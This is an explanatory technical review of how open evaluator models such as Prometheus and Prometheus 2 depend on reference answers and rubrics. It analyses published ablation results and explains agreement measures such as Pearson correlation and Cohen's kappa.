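# How far open evaluator models depend on reference answers and rubrics

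## What an evaluator model is given besides the response

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses and returns a verdict on their quality, often after writing feedback. The verdict is either a score for a single response, usually a whole number from 1 to 5 (direct assessment), or a choice between two responses (pairwise ranking). Developers use judges because having people grade long answers is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure little more than shared wording with a reference answer, so a good response in different words scores badly.

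A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that is instructed to grade responses but not trained to do so. A trained evaluator is fine-tuned on examples of judging. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open trained evaluator of the same name, with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and Auto-J date from the same year. The paper argued against relying on GPT-4 partly because its owner can change the model without notice, and partly because grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. Privacy is another reason to use an open evaluator. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes local open-weight judges such as Prometheus as the norm in clinical and company systems subject to privacy law.

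Kim and colleagues rate Prometheus on a par with GPT-4 as an evaluator, provided that the user gives Prometheus an answer that deserves full marks and a written scoring guide along with the response.

### The inputs and the verdict

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write direct assessment as a function:

f : (i, r, a, e) ↦ (v, s), where s ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

The evaluator's inputs are the instruction i (the user's prompt), the response r to be judged, the reference answer a, and the evaluation criteria, or rubric, e. Its outputs are written feedback v and a score s. The model writes the feedback before the score, which earlier studies had found brings scores closer to human ones. For pairwise ranking, two responses replace r, the feedback compares them, and s indicates the better one.

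A reference answer is an answer given to the judge either as correct or as deserving the top score. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares responses with the ground-truth answers of question-answering datasets. For Prometheus's training data, GPT-4 wrote two answers meant to earn the top score of 5 for each of 20,000 instructions; one became a response to grade and the other became the reference. Such a reference may well be correct, but it serves as the reference because GPT-4 wrote it when asked for a top-scoring answer.

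A rubric is a written statement of what to judge. In Prometheus, it consists of one criterion, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The training data contain 1,000 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded from 50 that the researchers wrote by hand. The prompt includes an instruction to grade strictly by the rubric and not in general. Pairwise rubrics in Prometheus 2 include only the criterion, since the model doesn't give scores in pairwise comparisons.

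Other researchers use "rubric" more broadly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for one prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, and an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension. An atomic rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions, so the judge doesn't have to choose a number.

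The supplied material consists of the reference answer and the rubric. Judging is reference-based if the prompt includes a reference answer and reference-free if it doesn't. Many tools permit both. For example, *RubriX* (2026) describes the rubric metric in the evaluation library Ragas as taking an optional reference.

### Three jobs

A judge that receives nothing but a prompt and a response has a good deal to do before it can give a score. Kim and colleagues, in the first Prometheus paper, split the task into three jobs:

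1. decide what matters in an answer to this prompt;
2. work out, at least roughly, what a good answer would be;
3. compare the response with the results of the other two jobs.

A rubric tells the evaluator model what matters in a response, so the model does not have to decide this itself. Similarly, a reference answer saves it from having to work out a good answer. Whatever it is given, the model must still make the comparison.

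This division assumes that a model that cannot solve a problem probably cannot grade other models' solutions to it either. The assumption is weaker when answers are easy to check. For example, a judge can check a proposed root of an equation by substituting it, even if it could not have found the root itself. But checking a long calculation or the date of an obscure treaty is close to answering the question again. Reference answers should therefore help most with reasoning and facts, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends them in particular for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. Rubrics should help most where graders could reasonably disagree about what makes a response good.

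Reference answers and rubrics overlap somewhat. An answer written to earn a 5 for formality is itself formal, so it shows part of what the rubric describes. A detailed rubric can likewise contain the answer. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has a model turn a reference-like answer into yes-or-no criteria, and a criterion such as "states that 375 pencils remain" would give the evaluator the correct answer, as a reference does.

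A judge without a reference answer can also write its own, called a self-generated reference, which nobody checks. Writing it makes the judge solve the problem explicitly, and perhaps more carefully, but adds no knowledge that the judge lacked.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "A shop receives 18 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 57 pencils. How many are left?" The correct answer is 432 − 57 = 375. A response explains the method clearly but miscalculates 18 × 24 as 442 and concludes that 385 pencils are left.

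Without a reference answer or rubric, the score depends on whether the judge ranks correctness above presentation and whether it redoes the multiplication correctly. The user cannot see either. A judge that does both might give a 1 or a 2, while one that reads for style or makes the same error might give a 5.

Adding a rubric that covers only clarity changes the correct score to 5, without giving the judge any information about the pencils. A judge that can't do arithmetic can still reach that score, and one that takes off points for the arithmetic error has departed from the rubric. A rubric on correctness would direct the judge to check the arithmetic, but the judge would still have to do the calculation itself.

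If a judge is given the correct answer, 375, but no rubric, it can see that 385 is wrong without doing the multiplication, so it can catch an error it would otherwise have missed. But the reference doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. One judge may give a 1 because the result is wrong, while another may give a 3 because the method is sound.

If the user supplies both the clarity rubric and the correct answer, the reference should not affect the score, since the number of pencils has no bearing on clarity. Likewise, in a pairwise ranking of the fluent response against one that consists only of "375", the clarity rubric favors the fluent one with or without a reference. Under a correctness rubric, "375" should win, and the reference can help a judge that multiplies badly. A self-generated reference helps only if the judge calculates 375 correctly. If the judge also gets 385, its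 reference will confirm the fluent response's mistake.

### Two ways to take an input away

Researchers measure how much an evaluator depends on an input by removing the input and checking how much worse the evaluator performs. In training-time removal, they train and test a new evaluator without the input, as Kim and colleagues did with the rubric and the reference answer in the first Prometheus paper. In test-time removal, they take an evaluator that had the input throughout its training and leave the input out of the test prompt, as the Prometheus 2 paper does with the reference answer.

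If a judge performs worse when its reference answer or rubric is removed at test time, the cause may be the missing information, a kind of prompt it never saw in training, or both. *BASED-XAI* (2022), a paper on methods for explaining model predictions, quotes a warning from Hooker and colleagues that these causes can't be separated without retraining. Retraining makes the prompt familiar, but the new model may also learn to compensate, for example by solving the problem before grading it, or by inferring the criterion from the reference answer when the rubric is missing.

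*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a work on gamma-ray astronomy, makes the same distinction. Analyzing a finished model shows which inputs it relies on, while retraining shows how much performance would suffer if an input were unavailable. Someone who has downloaded Prometheus and has no reference answers needs the test-time figure, which measures the loss when the finished model is run without them. A team that plans to build a judge for prompts without references needs the training-time figure, which measures the loss after retraining without them. A large loss at test time shows that this evaluator, with its particular training, does not work well without references, but an evaluator trained differently might.

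Prompted judges are a simpler case because they haven't been trained on a fixed judging format. A prompt without the reference is no more unfamiliar to them than one with it, so the resulting drop in performance is easier to attribute to the missing information.

### Pearson correlation and Cohen's kappa

Measuring a loss requires a standard, which is usually a set of human verdicts and sometimes the verdicts of a stronger model. For pairwise choices researchers often report plain accuracy, where guessing between two responses earns 50%. For scores they mostly report Pearson correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

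r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for the same response, and x̄ and ȳ are each rater's average score. The formula uses only each score's difference from that rater's average, so a judge that always scores one point too low is not penalized for it.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

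κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The term pₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The guide *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that chance has several definitions. One gives every category the same probability. Cohen's definition assumes that each rater guesses at random but uses each category at their own usual rate.

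Four invented responses show how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Response 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pearson r with human | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's κ with human | | −0.23 | 0.33 |

Judge A ranks the responses in the same order as the human but never gives the same score. Judge B swaps two responses but matches the human on the other two, so pₒ is 0.5. Each score makes up a quarter of both raters' scores, so pₑ is 0.25 and κ is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. This basic form of kappa counts a miss by one point as heavily as a miss by four, so it suits categories such as pass and fail better than fine scales.

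Kappa also discounts agreement that would be expected by chance. If a human passes 90 of 100 responses and a judge passes all 100, they agree 90% of the time, yet κ is 0. The gap is smaller in real studies. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the models closest to the human raters agreed with them on 79% of ratings, while kappa between humans and models was between 0.34 and 0.44. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, of which 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a kappa test, which required them to agree with human raters at least about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

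The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. A constant bias doesn't change how responses rank, but it can move many of them across a pass mark. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa on the pass-or-fail decision as well as correlation.

### Reward models and open-ended prompts

A reward model scores responses to train another model or to select among its answers. In training, the other model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. An evaluator model can fill this role, and Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus for it on human preference data, without a reference answer. If a mathematics problem has a known result, a short program can check the final figure without a judge. An open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers, so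 the program has no single figure to check against. Even "Name a color of the rainbow", an example from *RewardBench 2* (2025), has seven right answers, and a reference answer of "blue" helps little in judging "green". A request for a metaphor about time has no fixed list of right answers. Such prompts are common. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort short English queries from real chatbot users, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. These prompts seldom come with references because somebody would have to write each one, and it would still represent only one of the many answers that deserve full marks.

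## Prometheus: retraining the evaluator without each input

The Feedback Collection, the training set for Prometheus, has 1,000 rubrics, with 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, or 100,000 responses in all. Kim and colleagues trained the full evaluator on this data, then trained more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out one part of the data each time, to see how much worse they judged. GPT-4 wrote the data, and how much those results can show depends on how it did so.

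### How GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection

GPT-4 first expanded the set of 50 handwritten rubrics. Given four of them at a time, it proposed a new one and paraphrased it. Then, given a single rubric, it wrote a problem that tests the rubric's criterion, along with the reference answer. If the rubric concerned logical ability, the prompt asked for a math or coding problem.

In the last step, GPT-4 received the instruction, the rubric, the reference answer and a target score, and wrote a response that would deserve that score, followed by feedback explaining the score. The prompt required the response to be as long as the reference, because language-model judges tend to favor long answers. GPT-4 did this for every score from 1 to 5, producing 20,000 responses at each score. Each response is therefore labeled with the score GPT-4 aimed for, not a grade given after it was written.

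The ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system) used three test sets. Two make up Feedback Bench, which GPT-4 wrote by the same procedure. Each has 1,000 new instructions, but the "seen" set uses the training rubrics and the "unseen" set uses 50 new ones. For the third, Vicuna Bench, the researchers wrote a rubric for each of 80 existing chatbot prompts, and GPT-4 wrote a reference answer for each. WizardLM, Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and ChatGPT wrote the responses, and GPT-4 graded them.

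### What each removal cost

The table gives the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores, and in parentheses the loss compared with the full evaluator.

| Prometheus 7B | Seen rubrics | Unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 (−0.218) | 0.626 (−0.221) | 0.349 (−0.108) |
| No rubric | 0.837 (−0.023) | 0.745 (−0.102) | 0.355 (−0.102) |
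| No feedback training | 0.668 (−0.192) | 0.673 (−0.174) | 0.413 (−0.044) |

Kim and colleagues emphasize that removing the reference answer does the most damage, and on Feedback Bench it clearly does. On Vicuna Bench the two inputs matter almost equally: removing the reference lowers the correlation by 0.108, to 0.349, and removing the rubric lowers it by 0.102, to 0.355. That difference is too small to mean anything, because the paper's total of 2,360 test items leaves only one response for each of the 80 prompts. The full model's correlation of 0.457 over 80 responses has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.61. Comparisons between the versions are probably more precise, since they all grade the same responses, but not precise enough to separate 0.349 from 0.355. Starting from a different 7B base model gave Vicuna Bench correlations between 0.404 and 0.470, so removing either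 input lowers the correlation about twice as much as the worst of those swaps.

How much the rubric helps depends heavily on whether the evaluator was trained on it. GPT-4 wrote every instruction around a rubric, so an evaluator trained on 20 instructions for the same rubric can probably infer the criterion from the instruction alone, but this fails more often with new rubrics. On Feedback Bench's unseen rubrics, the loss from leaving out the rubric is 0.102, the same as on Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues' statement that leaving it out does little harm on Feedback Bench and matters mainly for other datasets therefore fits only the seen rubrics.

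Removing the reference lowers the evaluator's correlation with GPT-4 half as much on Vicuna Bench as on Feedback Bench. As a share of the full evaluator's correlation, however, the loss is about a quarter on all three test sets. The share lost by removing the rubric rises from 3% to 12% to 22%, the last on Vicuna Bench, where the two inputs matter about equally on either scale. The shares may be the fairer comparison, because even the full evaluator agrees much less with GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench and so has less agreement to lose.

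An evaluator trained without reference answers is still somewhat useful. It scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on seen rubrics (0.642 against 0.636) and beat it by wider margins on unseen rubrics (0.626 against 0.563) and Vicuna Bench (0.349 against 0.270). Llama-2-Chat 7B, the starting model for Prometheus 7B, scored 0.485, 0.463 and 0.175 on the same three tests without any training as a judge.

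There is limited evidence that the inputs were removed during training. The results table labels these versions "Training Ablation", and the paper points to Appendix C for details, but that appendix covers settings such as batch size and learning rate and does not describe the ablation. Kim and colleagues' code page gives one prompt for both training and use, with a slot for the reference, and no instructions for running the evaluator without it. The natural reading is that each version was retrained without the input, which was presumably missing from the test prompt too, so the figures don't show what happens when someone runs a finished Prometheus without a reference.

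### Agreement with GPT-4

For each instruction and rubric in Feedback Bench, GPT-4 wrote both the reference answer and the responses to be scored. It could see the reference while writing the responses, so the top ones resemble it and many of the weaker ones are probably spoiled versions of it. An evaluator could do well on this test by measuring how far a response departs from the reference, without knowing whether either is right. Removing the reference takes away that clue along with any help in solving the problem, so part of the 0.22 loss comes from the way GPT-4 made the test. A good response from another model might take a different approach and look nothing like the reference.

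GPT-4 does worse than Prometheus on this test. When it graded the Feedback Bench responses afterwards, its grades correlated at only about 0.74 with the target scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus has an advantage because it trained on the same kind of data, and that GPT-4's grades and its target scores are not equivalent.

Vicuna Bench avoids built-in resemblance because other models wrote the responses. But GPT-4 evidently consulted the reference when grading. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why someone might prefer a small local shop to a chain store with lower prices, and the rubric's criterion is whether the response gives a balanced view. GPT-4 gives a 4, noting that the response does not discuss the advantages of chain stores "as the reference answer did". Prometheus also gives a 4 and cites the same part of the reference. A judge without the reference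 could reasonably give a 5, since the user asked only about the small shop. That would lower its agreement with GPT-4 even though it had made no clear mistake.

The ablation doesn't use human scores, which would be a better standard. In a separate study of 45 responses, the full 13B evaluator's scores correlated at 0.897 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. The annotators saw the rubric and the reference too. The study left out all coding and mathematics questions, which Kim and colleagues offer as one reason why Prometheus could match GPT-4.

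### Later attempts at retraining

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) also removed the reference answers, using a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*. They translated the instructions and responses of the Feedback Collection into six languages, left the references and rubrics in English, and trained a separate evaluator, called Hercule, for each language. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Without references, kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.66 in Bengali and from 0.75 to 0.68 in German. The drop was between 0.06 and 0.09 in all six languages.

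The direction of the effect is therefore not specific to Llama 2 or English. Its size is hard to compare because kappa and Pearson correlation are different scales. The test set also has the same weakness as Feedback Bench. People wrote the prompts, but GPT-4o wrote the responses from the reference and a target score. Human reviewers checked that each response deserved its score, which makes the labels more trustworthy, but the responses still resemble the reference.

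Another group's results cast doubt on whether learning to write feedback improves the scores, as the last row of the ablation suggests. In that row, the version without feedback training did almost 0.2 worse on Feedback Bench. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, trained two models on Prometheus's data to predict only the score. Their correlations on the Prometheus test sets were between 0.81 and 0.85, close to those of the full evaluator. One of the two models was DeBERTa, a text classifier a twentieth of the size of a 7B model.

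Huang and colleagues don't make clear whether these models received the reference answer, and the templates they print for Prometheus have no slot for one. If the models did receive it, most of the loss that Kim and colleagues attribute to missing feedback disappears under a different training method. If they didn't, a small classifier with neither feedback nor references performed nearly as well as full Prometheus, which also casts doubt on the loss from removing the reference. Either way, one retrained model per condition is weak evidence of how much an input matters in general.

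### Removing both inputs

Kim and colleagues write that each component "contributes orthogonally" to the evaluator's performance, meaning that the benefits are separate and add up. Testing this would take an evaluator trained with neither the reference nor the rubric, which the paper doesn't include. If the losses add up, that evaluator should reach a correlation of 0.457 − 0.108 − 0.102 = 0.247 on Vicuna Bench. A much lower result would mean that each input partly makes up for the absence of the other, which is plausible because the two overlap. If the result were much higher, the inputs would be mainly useful together, for example because a judge needs the rubric to know which features of the reference to look for.

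*SedarEval* (2025) includes the baseline missing from the Prometheus ablation, with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, although it uses a different evaluator and measures correlation with human scores. The correlation is 0.733 for this baseline, 0.843 with a rubric tailored to the question, and 0.848 with both the rubric and a reference answer. The reference was never tested alone, so its effect without the rubric, which may already contain much of the answer, is unknown. Still, a reference can be nearly redundant once the rubric is specific enough, which is surprising given the large losses on Feedback Bench.

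### Does a reference spare the judge from solving the task?

Kim and colleagues argue that a reference spares the judge from solving the task itself, and they cite the large loss in performance without references as support. But the loss would also be large if the reference worked in other ways, as a sample of what GPT-4 considers a top answer or simply as something for good responses to resemble. Unlike these alternatives, their explanation predicts that the loss should be largest on reasoning and factual questions. The paper doesn't break down the ablation results by question type. Vicuna Bench has only seven coding items, too few to have much effect on the average, and the human study excluded the subjects where the effect should be strongest. Later experiments with expert-written references in finance and mathematics come closer to testing the prediction.

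In some of the paper's examples, Prometheus doesn't seem to benefit from the reference answer. In one, Suresh stands facing a pole just after sunrise, and its shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. ChatGPT answered east. GPT-4's feedback gives the correct direction, while Prometheus gives west in its feedback and scores the response 1. The paper doesn't print the reference answer for this item, so the reference could be wrong, but GPT-4 wrote it and gave the right direction in its own feedback.

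In another example, a C++ program should count how often one word occurs in a file, but it counts every word. GPT-4 found the error and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus judged it correct and gave it a 5. A reference program is of limited help here because two correct programs can differ in nearly every line, so the judge still has to work out what the code does. In the pencil problem of the previous section, the judge only has to compare two numbers. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate styles of feedback, so they can't show how often Prometheus makes such mistakes.

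Doddapaneni and colleagues found something similar when they examined cases where Hercule's score was off by two points or more. On mathematical and logical questions, the evaluator often ignored the reference and solved the problem itself. Its solutions tended to be right in German and French but were frequently wrong in languages with less training data. A judge given a correct reference doesn't need to solve the problem, but it may still try to, even after training on 100,000 examples with references.

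### The trial without references

Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus as a reward model without reference answers, but they removed the references only at test time. The evaluator had seen one with every training example. They used two collections of human preferences. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs of responses that test mainly helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. MT Bench human judgments records which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and allows ties. Prometheus scored each response separately, and the higher-scoring response counted as its choice. HHH Alignment doesn't allow ties, so the researchers rescored tied pairs until one response scored higher.

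| Judge | HHH Alignment (% correct) | MT Bench human judgments (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.00 | 34.26 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 72.85 | 51.78 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 73.76 | 52.34 |
| Prometheus 7B | 80.09 | 55.14 |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.19 | 57.72 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.73 | 57.12 |
| GPT-4 | 88.69 | 63.87 |

Both versions of Prometheus beat their base models by modest margins, so training with references carried over to prompts without them. On HHH Alignment, the 7B version got 177 pairs right, 16 more than its base model and three more than GPT-3.5-Turbo, while GPT-4 got 196. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic goal on MT Bench, where people agree with each other 81% of the time even with ties excluded, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

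The trial measured Prometheus's accuracy without reference answers, but not how much accuracy was lost by removing them, because nobody ran Prometheus on the same pairs with references. The evaluator also kept its rubric throughout. The results don't separate reasoning questions from the rest, so a good average could hide poor judgment on problems with a definite answer. Picking the better of two finished responses is also only part of what a reward model does, and Kim and colleagues left training with Prometheus's scores to future work.

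Prometheus did much worse in an outside test of factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran the 7B model on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up information, apparently without reference answers. Its accuracy was 47.9% on question answering, 44.5% on summaries and 51.0% on dialogues, while GPT-4 reached 72.5%, 72.0% and 84.5%. Prometheus scored a point or two lower with a rubric written for factuality than with its original prompt. A reference should be most useful for this kind of task, but without a second run that includes one, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from its absence.

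*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a later paper in the Prometheus family, trained evaluators both with and without reference answers. It reused the 1,000 rubrics to create data in five languages besides English, and gave only half of the new instructions a reference answer. When its 7B evaluator ranked translations of literary texts without a reference, its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.44, against 0.13 for Prometheus 2 7B. The mixed training may have helped, but the two evaluators also differ in their base models and training languages, and M-Prometheus was trained on examples of translation grading. In a separate comparison, adding those examples alone raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.42.

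## Prometheus 2: removing the reference answer at test time

The first Prometheus was tried as a reward model without reference answers, but that trial included no run with them for comparison. *Prometheus 2* makes this comparison at test time. Kim and colleagues took trained evaluators, had them score the same responses with and without a reference answer in the prompt, and measured agreement with human ratings each time. The rubric stayed in the prompt throughout.

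Prometheus 2 comes in two sizes, both built on open general-purpose models. The 7B version starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 8x7B version from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. For each size, the researchers trained one copy to score single responses, using the Feedback Collection, and another to choose between two responses, using pairs drawn from the same data. They then merged the two copies' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into one model that can do both tasks. Every instruction in the two datasets has a reference answer.

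### Two sets of human ratings

The first test set comes from *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which assembled 1,740 prompts from 122 existing datasets, including exam questions and school mathematics problems. The references are the datasets' own answers, and many are therefore known to be correct, unlike the references GPT-4 wrote for Prometheus's training data. FLASK has 12 general rubrics, each for one skill, such as logical correctness, factuality or readability. GPT-4 picked the three most relevant skills for each prompt. Ten human raters scored four chatbots' responses to 200 of the prompts.

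The chatbots wrote their responses without seeing the references, so FLASK avoids the built-in resemblance that weakens Feedback Bench. But the human raters did see the references. A judge without a reference therefore has less information than the raters it is supposed to match, and some of its disagreements with them may not be errors. The raters also disagreed with one another, more on some skills than on others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for logical correctness and only 0.09 for readability.

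BiGGen Bench, the second test set, covers a wider range of tasks, including reasoning, planning, safety and the use of software tools. Each prompt has its own reference answer and rubric. People wrote about half of the prompts, and GPT-4 drafted the rest for people to check. Kim and colleagues used 2,840 human ratings and left out the multilingual prompts. To qualify, the hired raters had to score four sample items much as GPT-4-1106 did, which may inflate that model's results when it is tested as a judge.

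### Scores with and without the reference

The table gives each judge's correlation with the human ratings, and the share of that correlation lost when the reference is removed.

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | Share lost | BiGGen, with reference | BiGGen, without | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.331 | 11% | 0.310 | 0.305 | 2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.386 | 0.377 | 2% | 0.322 | 0.320 | 1% |
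| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 22% | 0.455 | 0.403 | 11% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 26% | 0.472 | 0.424 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.374 | 0.354 | 5% | 0.252 | 0.236 | 6% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 9% | 0.599 | 0.554 | 8% |

All six judges do worse on both test sets without the reference answer. On FLASK, the two trained evaluators lose between a fifth and a quarter of their correlation with human ratings, while GPT-4-1106 loses less than a tenth. On BiGGen Bench, the drops in correlation are similar, at 0.052 and 0.048 for the trained evaluators and 0.045 for GPT-4-1106.

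One of the paper's main claims is that the 8x7B model halves the gap to GPT-4 on FLASK, with a correlation with human raters of 0.555, compared with 0.449 for the best earlier Prometheus model, the 13B version. This holds when the user has reference answers. Without them, the 8x7B model's correlation falls to 0.411, below what the 13B model achieved with them, and its gap to GPT-4-1106 grows from 0.124 to 0.205. On BiGGen Bench, the same gap barely changes, from 0.127 to 0.130.

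Using a larger model doesn't make up for the missing reference either. The 8x7B model is slightly better than the 7B model on FLASK with references and slightly worse without them. A difference of 0.014 is too small to draw conclusions from, but a larger model should be better at working out answers itself, and there is no sign of that here.

### Comparison with the base models

Kim and colleagues also compare the trained evaluators with their base models. In the text, they compare Prometheus 2's scores without a reference to the base models' scores *with* one, and don't point out the difference. On FLASK, for example, they compare the 7B evaluator's 0.425 with Mistral's 0.374. The matching score is Mistral's 0.331 without a reference, so the text understates how much training helped. In the table, both trained evaluators score higher without a reference than their base models do with one,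 on both test sets.

One of those four comparisons is doubtful because the table seems to mix two kinds of correlation. Its caption labels all the figures as Pearson correlations, but those for Mistral (0.374), Mixtral (0.386) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.374) match the Spearman correlations listed elsewhere in the paper. Spearman correlation compares how two raters rank the responses and ignores the distances between scores. In the paper's main results, the three models' Pearson correlations with FLASK's human raters are 0.377, 0.420 and 0.450, all with references. The table's figures for Prometheus 2 and GPT-4-1106 do match the Pearson correlations.

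Without references, the 8x7B evaluator reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.411. If its base model, Mixtral, reaches 0.420 with them, then training has only made up for the missing reference. The 7B evaluator's correlation is still about 0.05 higher than Mistral's.

The mix-up also affects the losses of the prompted judges. If their figures without references are Spearman correlations too, each row is consistent and the shares in the table are correct. If they are Pearson correlations, the true loss on FLASK is about 12% for Mistral, 10% for Mixtral and 21% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In that case, an untrained judge loses almost as much as Prometheus 2 7B. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which they are, and it has no second set of BiGGen results for these models to check against.

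### Why the trained evaluators lose more

One explanation is that training taught the evaluators to use the reference. Mistral and Mixtral do almost equally well on BiGGen Bench with or without it, presumably because they are poor at comparing a response with a reference. Prometheus 2 was trained with references, so it became better at the comparison and its performance drops more when the reference is removed.

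Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that training with references teaches a model to ground its judgments in them. They cite the comparison with the base models, which is the wrong evidence, because an evaluator that beats its base model with no reference in the prompt must have learned something else as well, such as how to apply a rubric or how severely to grade. The better evidence is that training helps more when a reference is present. On BiGGen Bench, it raises the 7B model's correlation by 0.145 with references and by 0.098 without them, so about two-thirds of the benefit remains when they are removed. The proportion is about the same for the 8x7B model.

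The other explanation is that the evaluator was never trained to score without a reference. It may have learned to read the reference, note what the response lacks and subtract points. That method would fail without a reference, even on a response the model could otherwise have judged well.

This account depends on whether the training prompts included a reference answer, which the paper does not make entirely clear. Its formulas list the reference among the inputs for both scoring and ranking, but the prompt templates in its appendix have no place for one. For scoring, the Feedback Collection and the published code of the first Prometheus both include a reference, so the printed template is probably the one for the test without references. It is harder to tell whether the ranking prompts included one. GPT-4-1106 was given the reference when it wrote the feedback on each pair, but it was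 instructed not to mention the reference and to write as if it already knew the answer. If the evaluator's own ranking prompts left the reference out, one of the two merged models was trained to judge without one.

Several results suggest that the unfamiliar prompt is not the main cause. The prompt is just as unfamiliar on BiGGen Bench as on FLASK, but the trained evaluators lose only about 0.05 on BiGGen Bench, compared with 0.12 and 0.14 on FLASK. If unfamiliarity causes roughly the same loss on both test sets, it explains at most about 0.05 of the loss on FLASK. The rest would have to come from a difference between the test sets, such as how much judging depends on the reference answer.

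When Ye and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt of GPT-4-0613, an earlier version of GPT-4, its Pearson correlation with FLASK's human raters also fell, from 0.732 to 0.566. This 23% drop is about the same as Prometheus 2 7B's, but GPT-4-0613 had no special training on prompts that contain references. Missing information alone can therefore cause a drop this large. GPT-4-1106 may lose less because it can solve more of the problems itself, although the two papers also used different prompts.

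The first Prometheus offers a rougher check on the effect of the unfamiliar prompt. Its developers seem to have retrained it without references, which would have made the prompt familiar, and it still lost about a quarter of its correlation with GPT-4's scores. Prometheus 2 loses about the same share on FLASK without retraining. If the unfamiliar prompt did much harm, Prometheus 2 should lose clearly more than the first model did. But the base models, test sets and graders all differ, so the match could be a coincidence.

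### An experiment that would separate the two

The direct test is to train a second Prometheus 2 on the same data with every reference deleted, then use it to score FLASK without references. If its result stays near 0.425, the original evaluator lacked the information in the references, and the prompt was not the problem. If the result recovers most of the way to 0.545, the original could have judged those responses without references but had never learned to do so.

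A third evaluator, trained with references in half of its examples and without them in the other half, would make the result easier to interpret. Because its training would cover both kinds of prompt, the gap between its scores with and without references would measure almost only the value of the information in the references. JudgeLM's developers trained their evaluator on a mixture of this kind.

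The researchers could also test this without any training by keeping the reference section of the prompt and filling it with uninformative text, such as a sentence saying that no reference is available. If performance recovered, that would show that the missing section itself had caused the drop. If it didn't, the result would show less, because Prometheus 2 never saw such a sentence in training either and might treat it as an answer that deserves full marks. The paper reports none of these experiments.

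### Can BiGGen's rubrics stand in for a reference?

A FLASK rubric for logical correctness applies to every problem that calls for that skill, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. A BiGGen rubric applies to one prompt and can be much more specific. For a mathematics problem, a criterion might be whether the response substitutes one variable for another correctly, which indicates the expected method and where mistakes are likely. The rubric then already supplies some of what a reference answer would, so removing the reference should do less harm.

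The results fit this idea, since both trained evaluators lose less than half as much on BiGGen Bench as on FLASK. *SedarEval* also found that a reference added almost nothing once the judge had a rubric tailored to the question. GPT-4-1106 supports the idea less clearly because it loses 9% on FLASK and 8% on BiGGen Bench, though a judge that can work out most answers has little use for hints.

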